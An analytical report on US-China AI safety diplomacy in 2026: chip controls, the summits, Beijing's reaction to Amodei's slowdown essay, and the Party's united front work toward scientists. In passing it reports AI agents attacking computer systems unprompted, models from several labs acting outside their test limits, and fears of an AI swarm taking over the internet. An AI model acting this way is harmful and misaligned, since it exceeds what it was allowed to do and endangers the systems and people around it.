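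But a lot of safety research runs on modest hardware. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute tested whether AI agents would choose catastrophic actions by running 14,400 simulated decisions on 12 existing models, so they did not have to train a frontier model. The field has also grown under the controls. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), citing Concordia AI, reports that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

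Her figures also show that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. A chip shortage is a poor explanation for why the other five didn't, because testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. More chips wouldn't necessarily help anyway, since nothing would oblige a company to use them for safety.

The argument from trust is harder to dismiss. Beijing can reasonably question whether Washington wants to reduce a shared danger when it is also trying to limit China's computing power. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued after Geneva that governments cannot fully separate AI talks from the rest of their relationship.

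How much this matters depends on what the two sides want to do together. They can warn each other of an accident without much trust, because each gains from the warning whatever the other intends. Brookings, the American think tank, has run a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua for years, and its *From Geneva* (2026) credits the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Washington and Moscow also signed arms control treaties during the Cold War while the West withheld its advanced computers from the Soviet Union.

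A limit on how powerful AI systems may become would require much more trust. A government that already suspects its rival of wanting to keep it behind will see such a limit as another way to do so. Good verification would only partly help, because it can show that both sides are obeying a rule but not that the rule is fair. The IDAIS red lines are limits of this kind, so distrust is a bigger obstacle to the scientists' boldest proposals than to anything the two governments have agreed so far.

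Lifting the controls could also increase the risks that the talks are supposed to reduce. With more chips, Chinese companies could build stronger models sooner, and American companies would have a new reason to hurry. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so terrorists and criminals would get the stronger models too. The exchange would also be lopsided, because the United States could not take back chips already running in Chinese data centres if China later broke a promise about safety testing.

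One reply to this is that, if Xue is right that the controls push Chinese companies to innovate, lifting them might slow China's effort to replace American chips, and Washington would keep some leverage. Another is that the controls have not kept China far behind. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an openly available model close to the American frontier. Both points make the safety benefit of the controls less certain, but neither shows that lifting them would make anyone safer. Without evidence of that, a deal would not be worth making on safety grounds.

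### Americans link chips and safety too

Chinese scholars can answer that the Americans first linked export controls to AI safety. People in Washington often argue that a lead in chips gives American companies time to slow down and test their models without being overtaken. On that view the controls are themselves a safety measure, which makes it difficult to tell Beijing that the controls are irrelevant to a safety dialogue.

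*US-China AI cooperation and competition* reported that President Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Concern about competition is therefore limiting safety measures within the United States, even without any demand from Chinese negotiators.

The reply shows that chips are a legitimate subject for a dialogue, and that a Chinese participant who raises them isn't necessarily steering it. But it doesn't justify making cooperation on safety conditional on lifting the controls. American officials have gone to safety talks without first requiring China to accept the controls, and by the same standard China can object to the controls and still attend.

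### Should governments keep safety out of trade talks?

Thorbecke, a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, argues that governments should insulate the AI talks from the economic contest and that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She wants each side to know enough about the other's fears, and how it is addressing them, that suspicion stops being an excuse for recklessness, though she doesn't expect them to trust each other. Singer also wants narrow talks, starting with how to test models for extreme risks. He thinks each side should withhold some information, such as the prompts it uses to draw sensitive data out of a model.

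Bargaining incentives support keeping safety cooperation separate from export controls. If Beijing could trade safety measures for chips, it would have a reason to hold back measures it would otherwise take for its own sake. Washington would have the same reason to hold back its own. Trade deals are also short-lived. A safety channel set up as part of a tariff truce might lapse with the truce, possibly in the same month as a serious accident.

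The problem with separating AI safety talks from trade is that trade gives presidents a reason to meet. For two years after Geneva, nobody managed to arrange a second official meeting on AI alone. The dialogue resumed at a summit where the leaders also wanted agreements on tariffs and investment, and the officials who took it up were already meeting about trade. A dialogue kept entirely separate from trade might have been better designed, but it might never have happened.

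### What the 2026 summits did

In practice the two governments have discussed safety and trade together but have not made one depend on the other.

The United States and China signed nothing on AI guardrails at the Beijing summit in May, and the licensed chips did not ship, as Stan notes. If the two governments had agreed to exchange one for the other, neither carried out its part.

The September talks mixed the subjects more thoroughly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed trade, AI and critical minerals at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan, with an expiring tariff truce at the top of the list, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The official Chinese report, which China Daily ran as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in a single sentence, its last.

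At the White House four days later, the two sides extended the truce by two months and apparently left technology restrictions for the next round of trade talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The AI dialogue went ahead anyway. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) likewise lists the dialogue among the things the summit launched and technology competition among those it left unresolved. If Beijing had made relief from the restrictions a condition of the dialogue, the dialogue should have stalled too.

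November was a harder test, because Washington did what Xiao had asked it to avoid and issued the rule on overseas data centres three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent's department had written the rule with the National Security Council, according to The Korea Times, while Bessent himself was in charge of the American side of the AI talks. Xi still met Trump, for about an hour, and welcomed him in person at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The dispute over chips remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). By his own account in AsiaOne, Bessent came home with the agreement on human involvement in military decisions.

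Beijing may have taken the rule calmly because it had expected something similar. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators were predicting tighter US controls before the September summit. Beijing may also have cared more about tariffs than about data centres in Malaysia.

Neither government has confirmed that the AI dialogue held its November session. If Beijing cancelled the session because of the chip rule, it applied a condition that none of its officials had stated in public. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and negotiators will have to address the technology restrictions they put off in September in the next round of trade talks.

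## Why do Chinese officials and state media call Western AI safety warnings a tool of containment?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for the AI industry to slow down and for Washington to keep denying China advanced chips. Chinese state media replied that his talk of safety was a cover for containment, the official Chinese term for an American policy of holding back China's development.

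Chinese participants in dialogues sometimes make a milder version of this accusation, so organisers need to know how much of it is fair. When a prominent American proposed slowing down, the Chinese press attacked him for it. That reaction counts against the view of critics who suspect Beijing of promoting AI safety abroad to slow its American rivals.

### The accusation before the essay

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said the world must keep AI under human control and opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington has cited national security to justify its blacklists and chip controls, and Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials fear Washington will use AI safety the same way. She reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the coming official talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological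 rise. Foreign analysts read the account for hints of official thinking, but it does not speak for any ministry.

The Cold War comparison was not new either. *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026), a 22 July editorial in the state-run Global Times, discussed an American commentator's remark that the United States treats AI like nuclear weapons and China treats it like nuclear energy. Its writers blamed a "technological Cold War mentality" for chip controls, limits on access to the best American models and suspicion of open-source AI.

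### Who said what in September

On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities. The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusation further proof that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson also said China was willing to hold the AI dialogue the two presidents had agreed on.

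Three days later, Amodei (2026) published the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting development. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call.

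Amodei was much harsher on China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead. He also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but in the meantime he wanted Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling, distillation and the theft of finished models. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting these measures to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

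The Global Times answered on 13 September with the commentary that made the phrase "Cold War playbook" famous. English-language reports such as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quoted its attack on Amodei's "true agenda" but left out a concession. In the full Chinese text, which the Beijing Daily reposted (北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026)), the commentator acknowledges that rapid progress in AI has indeed brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and calls this a problem facing all of humanity. The commentator objects to the order of Amodei's plan, in which America first cuts off China's supplies to widen the gap and then offers, with conditions, to negotiate a joint slowdown.

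On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. In a longer version of his answer, quoted in another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), he also called on all parties to promote the open and inclusive development of AI. He did not use the word "containment" or discuss how fast companies should go in either version.

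*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) made the official reaction look sharper than it was. It reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry had used almost those words about distillation on 9 September, before the essay existed. Stan cited a Global Times report, which may have repeated the older remark. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News reports the two ministries and the two subjects separately.

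| Date | Speaker | Subject | Accusation | View of the danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Commerce ministry | American notice on distillation | "Technological hegemony" | Both countries should manage the risks |
| 13 September | Global Times commentary | Amodei's essay | "Cold War playbook" | Loss of control threatens everyone |
| 13 September | Three researchers, in the Global Times | Amodei's essay | Hostility and commercial motives | One says long-term risks deserve attention |
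| 14 September | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Amodei's essay | "Fearmongering" | Names none |
| 16 September | Trade and telecoms experts, in the Global Times | American debate on a slowdown | Protectionism aimed at China | One calls it a "packaged narrative" |

The accusation of containment against Amodei came from a state-controlled Chinese newspaper and the experts it quoted. The government's own spokesperson was more careful.

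### How good is the argument?

The commentaries together make an argument with four premises:

1. American leaders want to keep China behind in AI.
2. They use safety to justify restrictions on China.
3. The companies that issue the warnings profit from them.
4. A slowdown on American terms would keep China in second place.

From these the commentators conclude that American calls for safety are containment by another name.

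American statements and policy strongly support the claim that the United States wants to keep China behind. In early 2025 Amodei wrote that export controls would decide "whether we end up in a unipolar or bipolar world", as quoted by 404 Media. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic proposed to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly called the lead over China critical, and President Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei had also asked Washington to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, and two months later the government issued a rule with that aim.

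The link between safety and restrictions is also real, and Amodei says so openly. Like many people in Washington, he treats America's lead as a source of safety. Anthropic adds in its May paper that a larger lead would help it engage Chinese experts on safety. A Chinese reader may reasonably wonder why those experts would be more willing to talk if China were further behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asks in ABC News' report what cooperation on the most advanced AI would look like if Washington denies China the computing power to build it.

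But the chip controls don't depend on fears of losing control of AI. The Biden administration introduced them mainly on military grounds, and the Trump administration has kept them while rejecting a slowdown in AI development. If American scientists stopped warning about loss of control, the chip controls would very probably stay. At most, AI safety is one more reason for a policy Washington already had.

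The commercial motive is plausible. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that a company whose product seems decisive for national security becomes "strategic infrastructure" and gains a higher valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. It also refuses to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they are based, as its representative Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee. China's commerce ministry seems to have had such rules in mind on 9 September, when its spokesperson, according to Xinhua's longer Chinese report, attacked unnamed American AI companies for putting broad geographical restrictions in their user agreements.

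American companies have profited from talk of a Chinese threat before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI used such talk to press for more Pentagon spending on AI and then won large defence contracts. But those companies wanted Washington to speed up. A company that asks for limits on its own pace takes a risk they did not, unless it expects the limits to hurt its rivals more.

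A warning can be true even when the person giving it profits from it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published just before the September summit, lists models that acted outside the limits of their tests that summer. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3. Amodei's motives can't explain what a Chinese model did in a test, so Beijing would have reason to worry about that behavior even without his warnings.

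The last premise, that a slowdown would keep China in second place, depends on how much Amodei's plan would slow American and Chinese companies, which nobody knows. If pacing delays the Americans by six months and tighter chip controls delay the Chinese by nine, the American lead grows by three months. If the controls delay the Chinese by only three months, the lead shrinks by three. Amodei and the Global Times both expect the lead to grow. Some Western critics expect it to shrink, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

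Even some Americans who want an AI deal with China accept that its terms are a problem. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) writes that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. He concludes that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get Beijing to accept a mutual pacing deal. Such threats would do little to reassure anyone who already sees safety as a pretext for pressure.

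Even if all four premises are true of Amodei's plan, the conclusion is too broad. His plan was not American policy, and the president dismissed it within a day or so. Some forms of safety cooperation, such as a channel for reporting accidents, also put no limit on what a Chinese company can build.

On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. The next day the Global Times, addressing the president's dismissal, quoted experts who said that the calls to slow down and the refusal to slow down were both attempts to contain China. This weakens the newspaper's case, because if both count as containment, it is hard to think of an American policy on the pace of AI that wouldn't.

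### Safety itself, or American terms?

Most of the official and semi-official statements object to terms that the United States would set alone, and few deny that AI is dangerous. The commerce ministry offered talks on the basis of equality, and the Global Times commentator accepted the danger of losing control of AI before attacking Amodei's remedy. Xiao Qian had proposed a joint technical working group with the Americans ten days before she criticised him. She can consistently want joint safety work and object to a plan that would keep China behind.

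The Chinese government also warns about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks from AI on the same weekend as Amodei's essay. One of them is a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). ABC News quotes Chen calling for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks".

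Chen's ministry runs counter-espionage and much of China's foreign intelligence, so his list unsurprisingly includes the regime's security. His essay shows that a senior official takes AI risk seriously, but he may mean a quite different risk from the one that worries scientists at a dialogue. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, is closer to the scientists' concerns because it lists loss of human control among the risks.

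Other Chinese commentators do attack the warnings themselves. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, told the Global Times that runaway AI was a story investors told to protect their interests. Many ordinary readers may find the scenario foreign. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it off, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. People who trust the state to do that will fear loss of control less, whatever they think of American motives.

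The Chinese press is not always hostile. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a sympathetic Chinese article about an earlier essay by Amodei. The article called him "gentle and elegant", although he had already campaigned for chip controls and had written of the Chinese Communist Party as a route to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". That article would be hard to explain if state media followed a standing order to discredit Western safety warnings. The timing of the September essay probably mattered more, since it appeared four days after the American notice on distillation and less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington.

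Several Western writers make much the same criticisms as Chinese critics do. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique of Anthropic's May paper, says that the company uses the expectation of very rapid progress to create something like a state of emergency. It also argues that chip controls look worse over a longer period, because they push China to build its own advanced chips. A Chinese professor who makes these criticisms at a dialogue may be repeating the official line, but may equally have read the same newsletters as the American participants.

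### Why would Beijing reject a slowdown?

In September, the leaders of two top American laboratories publicly asked for a slowdown, with Musk's support. Chinese state media attacked the whole proposal, and no Chinese official is on record as welcoming any part of it. Some critics suspect that Beijing encourages talk of AI risk abroad so that American companies will slow down while Chinese ones catch up. If so, Beijing passed up its best opportunity yet, since it could have welcomed the American restraint while objecting to the chip controls.

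The simplest explanation is that Beijing has no plan to slow AI down. Its official programme is to spread AI faster and further, especially to poorer countries, and a campaign to slow the technology would fit badly with that. The limits proposed in the IDAIS statements would also bind Chinese developers, which is further evidence against such a plan. One episode can't rule out a quieter effort, but anyone who believes in one has to explain why state newspapers worked against it.

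Another possible explanation is that different parts of the Chinese state want different things. A nationalist newspaper looks for American hypocrisy, the commerce ministry defends companies, the state security ministry looks for threats to the Party, and scientists at public universities want limits on dangerous systems. One agency could find a scientists' dialogue useful while a newspaper ridicules its premise. Such differences surely exist in a government as large as China's, but they aren't needed to explain the statements from that week in September, which fit together quite well: China will manage AI risks at home, will discuss them with the United States as an equal, and will resist restrictions aimed at Chinese companies.

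Or Beijing might want only the American side to slow down. In the Global Times, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua accused American companies of the same kind of wish: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A country that is slightly behind has an obvious interest in the leader slowing down, and Chinese officials may well hope for it. But attacking Amodei was a poor way to achieve that. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down as well. The hostile reaction strengthened Trump and Johnson's case against him, when a hint that China was willing to slow down would have helped him.

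Beijing may have understood this and attacked the plan so that it would seem more respectable in Washington, where Chinese praise would have doomed it. That theory can't be tested, because praise, silence and criticism would all be consistent with it.

The absence of a plan therefore explains the reaction best, perhaps together with a hope for American restraint that nobody in Beijing acted on. But the events of September are limited evidence, because Amodei tied his proposed slowdown to chip controls, and Beijing has never had to answer an offer of equal limits without them. Unofficial dialogues are a good place to find out how it would respond. An organiser could ask Chinese participants to draft a limit that applies equally to laboratories in both countries, which would be difficult for anyone who wanted to restrain only the Americans.

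Less than two weeks after the "Cold War playbook" commentary, China agreed to the channel for AI incidents, even though the chip controls were still in force. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) applauds that channel and repeats that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing still objects to the controls, but it has accepted a form of cooperation that does not limit the speed of Chinese development.

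## What is united front work, and how does it reach foreign scientists?

The scientists' joint statements and the quarrel over Amodei's essay don't show any official directing a dialogue. Critics who still suspect state direction often point to united front work, the Chinese Communist Party's efforts to win over outsiders. This work relies mainly on relationships, so comparing texts could miss it.

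### From Lenin to Xi Jinping

The united front began as Lenin's advice to communists who faced a stronger enemy. In *"Left-Wing" Communism: An Infantile Disorder* (1920), he told them to accept any mass ally they could find, even one that was "temporary, vacillating, unstable, unreliable and conditional". China's communists allied with the much larger Nationalist Party in the 1920s, under pressure from Moscow. The Nationalists turned on them in 1927, but the two parties formed a second alliance in 1937 against Japan. In 1939 Mao Zedong called the united front one of the Communist Party's three "magic weapons", along with armed struggle and building the Party itself.

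Mao's wartime essays contain the method, which comes down to four steps:

1. Decide who the main opponent is at the moment.
2. Unite with everyone who has a reason to resist that opponent, whatever else they believe.
3. Win over the undecided, for example with posts, protection or respect.
4. Isolate whoever is left, so that nobody comes to their defence.

When the main opponent changes, the Party starts again from the first step, and a former ally can become a target. At the first national conference on united front work, in the spring of 1950, Mao named imperialism, feudalism and the remnants of the Nationalists as the main targets, according to commonprogram.science's *1950 Meetings*. Chinese private businessmen were not on the list, but two years later Mao wrote that they no longer counted as an intermediate class. By the end of 1956 the state had taken control of nearly all their firms.

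The Australian scholar Gerry Groot argued in *Managing Transitions* (2004) that the Party relies on united front work most when it is changing course and needs help from groups it does not control. Xi Jinping's account in the Party journal *Qiushi* (2024) is compatible with that. He lists five successive united fronts, each suited to a different stage of the Party's rise and rule. The present one is the "patriotic united front". At a conference in 2015, Xi revived a phrase of Mao's when he called the united front a "magic weapon" for strengthening the Party's rule and achieving national rejuvenation.

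An outsider can apply the four steps to AI, though the Party's published rules on united front work mention neither AI nor foreign scientists. The main opponent would be the American officials who support chip controls, the allies would be companies that want to sell to China, and the scientists would be the undecided people in the middle. Some critics imagine the dialogues in roughly this way.

### What the Party's regulations cover

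The rules for united front work are the *Regulations on United Front Work of the Communist Party of China*, which the Party issued on a trial basis in 2015 and revised in December 2020. An official of the Party's United Front Work Department told Xinhua (2021) that the trial version was the Party's first internal regulation on the subject.

The second of the 61 articles describes the united front as a magic weapon for "consolidating the Party's ruling position". Article 4 requires officials to make friends outside the Party "widely and deeply" and to respect and look after the interests of allies, so the people they befriend should benefit too.

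Article 5 lists twelve target groups, including members of China's eight minor political parties, intellectuals outside the Party, religious believers, private business owners, people who have studied abroad, and overseas Chinese. The last group covers any other people whom the Party needs to "contact and unite". Officials should concentrate on "representative figures", meaning people with achievements and some influence.

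The list does not mention foreigners without Chinese ancestry, though its catch-all could include them. Article 37, on work abroad, is mostly about Chinese citizens overseas and opposition to Taiwanese independence. It ends with the broader task of promoting friendship between China and other countries and creating "a good international environment".

Other descriptions are broader. China Daily's *Party's hard work bears fruit* says the main function is to manage relations with elites outside the Party who have "social, commercial or academic influence", inside and outside China. Groot wrote in 2014 that the department's work abroad also includes influencing foreigners who are not of Chinese origin. The Australian analyst Alex Joske quoted the passage in testimony to a US congressional commission (Joske (2023)).

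Whether united front work targets a scientist at an AI safety dialogue therefore depends a good deal on the scientist's background. Chinese professors outside the Party are clearly targets, particularly if they earned a doctorate abroad, as many senior AI researchers in Beijing did. Chinese citizens working in Western laboratories are also targets. A Canadian or British scientist with no family connection to China is at the edge of the formal remit. Being a target shows only that the Party would like a person's support.

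### The bodies involved

Several Chinese organisations deal with influential foreigners, and only some of them belong to the united front system.

| Body | Outsiders it mainly deals with | Place in the united front system |
|---|---|---|
| United Front Work Department | Chinese elites outside the Party, ethnic and religious groups, overseas Chinese | Coordinates it |
| Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference | Prominent Chinese people from the minor parties, business, science and other fields | Its main public forum |
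| Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries | Foreign cities, friendship societies and public figures | Usually counted as part of it, but also works with the foreign ministry |
| Propaganda Department and State Council Information Office | Mass audiences and foreign journalists | Separate |
| International Liaison Department | Foreign political parties and politicians | Separate |
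| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Foreign governments | Separate |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence sources and targets | Separate |

The United Front Work Department answers to the Party's Central Committee. In March 2018 it absorbed the government's Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, according to CSET's *2017 Annual Budget of the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office*. A leading group of senior officials oversees the department and has its office inside it.

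The Consultative Conference advises the government but cannot legislate. It lets the Party hear from influential outsiders and honour them in public. The regulations require at least 60% of its members to come from outside the Party, and the department nominates them. CECC's *Party Calls for Stronger National Consultative Body To Enhance Party Governance* (2006) describes a Party document that gave the conference a larger consultative role but required continued Party control.

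The separation in the table is less clear in practice. China Matters' *What should Australia do about…* reports that at least 26 Party and state bodies took part in the leading group's activities in 2017, but that it is unclear how the coordination works. As an example of overlap, Peter Mattis, an American specialist on Chinese intelligence, told the US Senate that local Chinese police forces set up unofficial "police stations" abroad with the help of united front affiliates (Mattis, 2025). But Diamond and Schell found in *China's Influence and American Interests* that no single organisation oversees all of China's influence operations abroad.

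American politicians tend to describe a more unified effort. In November 2023, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP released a six-page memo known as "United Front 101" (dated in the committee's *Memos/Fact Sheets*). The memo calls united front work a "unique blend of engagement, influence activities, and intelligence operations", as quoted in The Daily Wire's *House Panel Releases Memo On China's 'Influence' Strategy In The U.S*. In a speech about the memo, *Chairman Gallagher Explains United Front 101* (2023), the chairman uses the term much more loosely, connecting it with subjects as different as Xinjiang and stolen laboratory research.

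It matters which Chinese body is interested in an AI safety dialogue, because each might want something different from it. The foreign ministry might want to know what Americans would accept in a treaty, and the security ministry might want to know what a laboratory's next model can do. A propaganda official might only want a quotation. The United Front Work Department is not the obvious body to lead on any of these, and its clearest interest is in the Chinese professors who attend.

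### Channels into science

Universities are the most direct channel. Article 10 of the regulations requires the Party committee of every university and research institute to make an office responsible for united front work, and those with a lot of this work must have a dedicated office. The work mainly targets academics with senior titles and the leaders of research fields. At the 2015 conference, Tsinghua's Party committee gave a talk on universities as a base for training influential people outside the Party. The talk appears in Xi'an Jiaotong University's study materials. Several of the Chinese institutes in AI safety dialogues are at Tsinghua, but Article 10 applies to all Chinese universities, so it does not distinguish these institutes from other university departments in China.

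The Western Returned Scholars Association brings together people who have studied abroad. The regulations describe it as the Party's "bridge and link" to them and its assistant in working with them. Its members keep friends, former supervisors and co-authors overseas. If officials wanted someone a foreign professor already trusts to invite him, they could find that person among the association's members.

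The China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, has its own group of seats in the Consultative Conference and represents Chinese scientists in international bodies. Most of its work is typical of scientific associations, such as running conferences and publishing journals. Because of this dual role, a foreign society looking for a Chinese partner may end up working with a united front organisation without intending to.

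Talent recruitment aims instead to bring skills and technology to China. In 2004, as Party secretary of Zhejiang province, Xi told officials dealing with overseas Chinese to make friends widely, stay in touch with "key people" and attract capital, technology and talent, according to a collection of his remarks published by Northwest University (西北大学). In 2008 the Party launched the Thousand Talents programme, which offered scientists abroad generous salaries and laboratories. The Organisation Department, the Party's personnel office, led the programme, and the United Front Work Department runs the association for its participants, according to Gallagher.

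The programme recruited some foreigners with no Chinese background. The best-known is Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist. A university in Wuhan had promised him up to $50,000 a month. In December 2021 an American jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying to investigators about his part in the programme. The case shows how much a Chinese institution would pay for a leading scientist's expertise. It had nothing to do with his opinions, and using his expertise did not require him to say anything about Chinese policy.

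Honorary posts and conferences are harder to classify. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, like the Royal Society in London, elects foreign members, mostly for good scientific reasons. The World AI Conference in Shanghai is openly a government event, where the premier announces initiatives and companies show products. Foreign speakers lend it some prestige, but they know the government is the host.

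### How a foreign scientist might be cultivated

Take a well-known computer scientist in Europe who has no Chinese relatives and sometimes advises her government. If Chinese officials set out to make a friend of her, the process would probably go something like this:

1. Selection. Somebody notices that she is influential. The regulations tell Party committees to discover, train, use and manage "representative figures", but they mean Chinese ones, and Xi's advice about key people was about overseas Chinese. For her this step is an inference.
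2. Invitation. A Chinese colleague asks her to give a lecture or join a dialogue. Such invitations are common and public. Whether an official suggested this one is almost never on record, and the colleague may not know either.
3. Hospitality. She stays in a good hotel, and a vice-minister makes time to see her. Anne-Marie Brady, a New Zealand political scientist, documented this in *Making the Foreign Serve China* (2003), a history of how the Party has managed foreign visitors and residents. The regulations teach a similar manner towards Chinese outsiders: officials should treat them with sincerity, appeal to their feelings, reason with them and give them practical help.
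4. A title. A university makes her an honorary professor, or a ministry puts her on an advisory committee. The institution usually announces the appointment. Its motive is usually a guess.
5. A request. Someone asks her for an interview, an introduction to a minister at home or a signature on a statement. For AI scientists this is the least documented step. It is also the most important, because until somebody asks for something the state has gained little beyond goodwill.
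6. Quotation. State media present her to Chinese readers as a foreign friend who supports China's approach. This is easy to document, because it happens in print. Fang Kecheng, a Chinese media researcher, counted about 600 foreigners whom the *People's Daily* had called "old friends of the Chinese people" between 1949 and 2010.

Brady's later paper *Magic Weapons* (2017), a study of Chinese influence in New Zealand, supports the sequence as a general pattern. She lists co-opting foreigners to promote China's foreign policy goals as one of four main kinds of influence activity under Xi. But her cases are mostly politicians, business people and leaders of the local Chinese community. Officials can offer a former minister a seat on a company board, which is worth much more to him than an honorary professorship is to a Turing Award winner.

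State media can also quote a foreign scientist without going through the first five steps. To present the UN as endorsing the new AI organisation in Shanghai, Xinhua only had to pick a useful phrase from António Guterres's speech, and it can do the same with a scientist who has never been to China. So a flattering quotation in the Chinese press is poor evidence that anyone cultivated the person quoted. A better sign would be a request that followed a favour, particularly a request from someone other than the scientist's usual colleagues.

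The Party cares about this kind of publicity partly because of how it claims legitimacy at home. In The Strategist's *The party speaks for you* (2020), a summary of his longer report, Joske calls the method co-opting representatives. The Party wins over prominent members of a group, then "claims the right to speak on behalf of" all of it. In a scientists' dialogue, the danger would be more that Beijing presents a few foreigners as speaking for scientists worldwide than that those foreigners change their minds.

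### The State Council Counsellors' Office

Prominent Chinese academics serve as State Council counsellors, a title that critics cite as a united front post. The State Council Counsellors' Office advises China's central government. The State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020) lists eleven new counsellors appointed by Premier Li Keqiang in August 2020, including Dai Qionghai, a Tsinghua professor who works on AI, and Zhu Guangyao, a former vice-minister of finance.

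The critics' description is accurate. Under Article 45 of the Party's regulations, counsellors' offices have a "united front and advisory" nature, and at least 70% of counsellors must come from outside the Party. The United Front Work Department guides the offices' work under Article 9. The department's head attended the 2020 ceremony, where Li called the counsellor system pioneering work for the Party's united front.

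The office has this label because the new communist government set it up in November 1949 to give a role to respected people who were not communists, including former Nationalist officials who had accepted the Party's leadership. It began appointing Party members only in the 2000s, according to China Daily's *New experts named to counselors' office to assist national policy* (2016). The office had 56 counsellors in 2016. Under a 2010 ordinance, counsellors are normally between 55 and 65 when first appointed, serve terms of up to five years and leave by 70.

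Under Inner Mongolia's 2019 rules implementing the ordinance, counsellors' duties are to carry out research, supervise the regional government and criticise it where necessary, comment on draft regulations, "take part in patriotic united front work", and do other tasks the government assigns. They can report directly to the region's leaders. They must support the Party's leadership and keep state secrets, and they are assessed every year. The government can dismiss them for activities that don't fit the position and have harmful results, which leaves it plenty of discretion.

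The rules do not specify what patriotic united front work consists of. Some of it is tame. In April 2025 State Council counsellors went to Fujian for a united front study activity, on a trip that included a seminar on the province's shipbuilding heritage, according to a notice from Fujian's government. But the work can involve foreigners. The People's Government of Beijing Municipality lists the duties of the city's office, which include carrying out united front policy and, as a separate item, organising counsellors' exchanges with foreign institutions. A counsellor who meets foreign experts may therefore be doing part of the job, at least in Beijing's city government.

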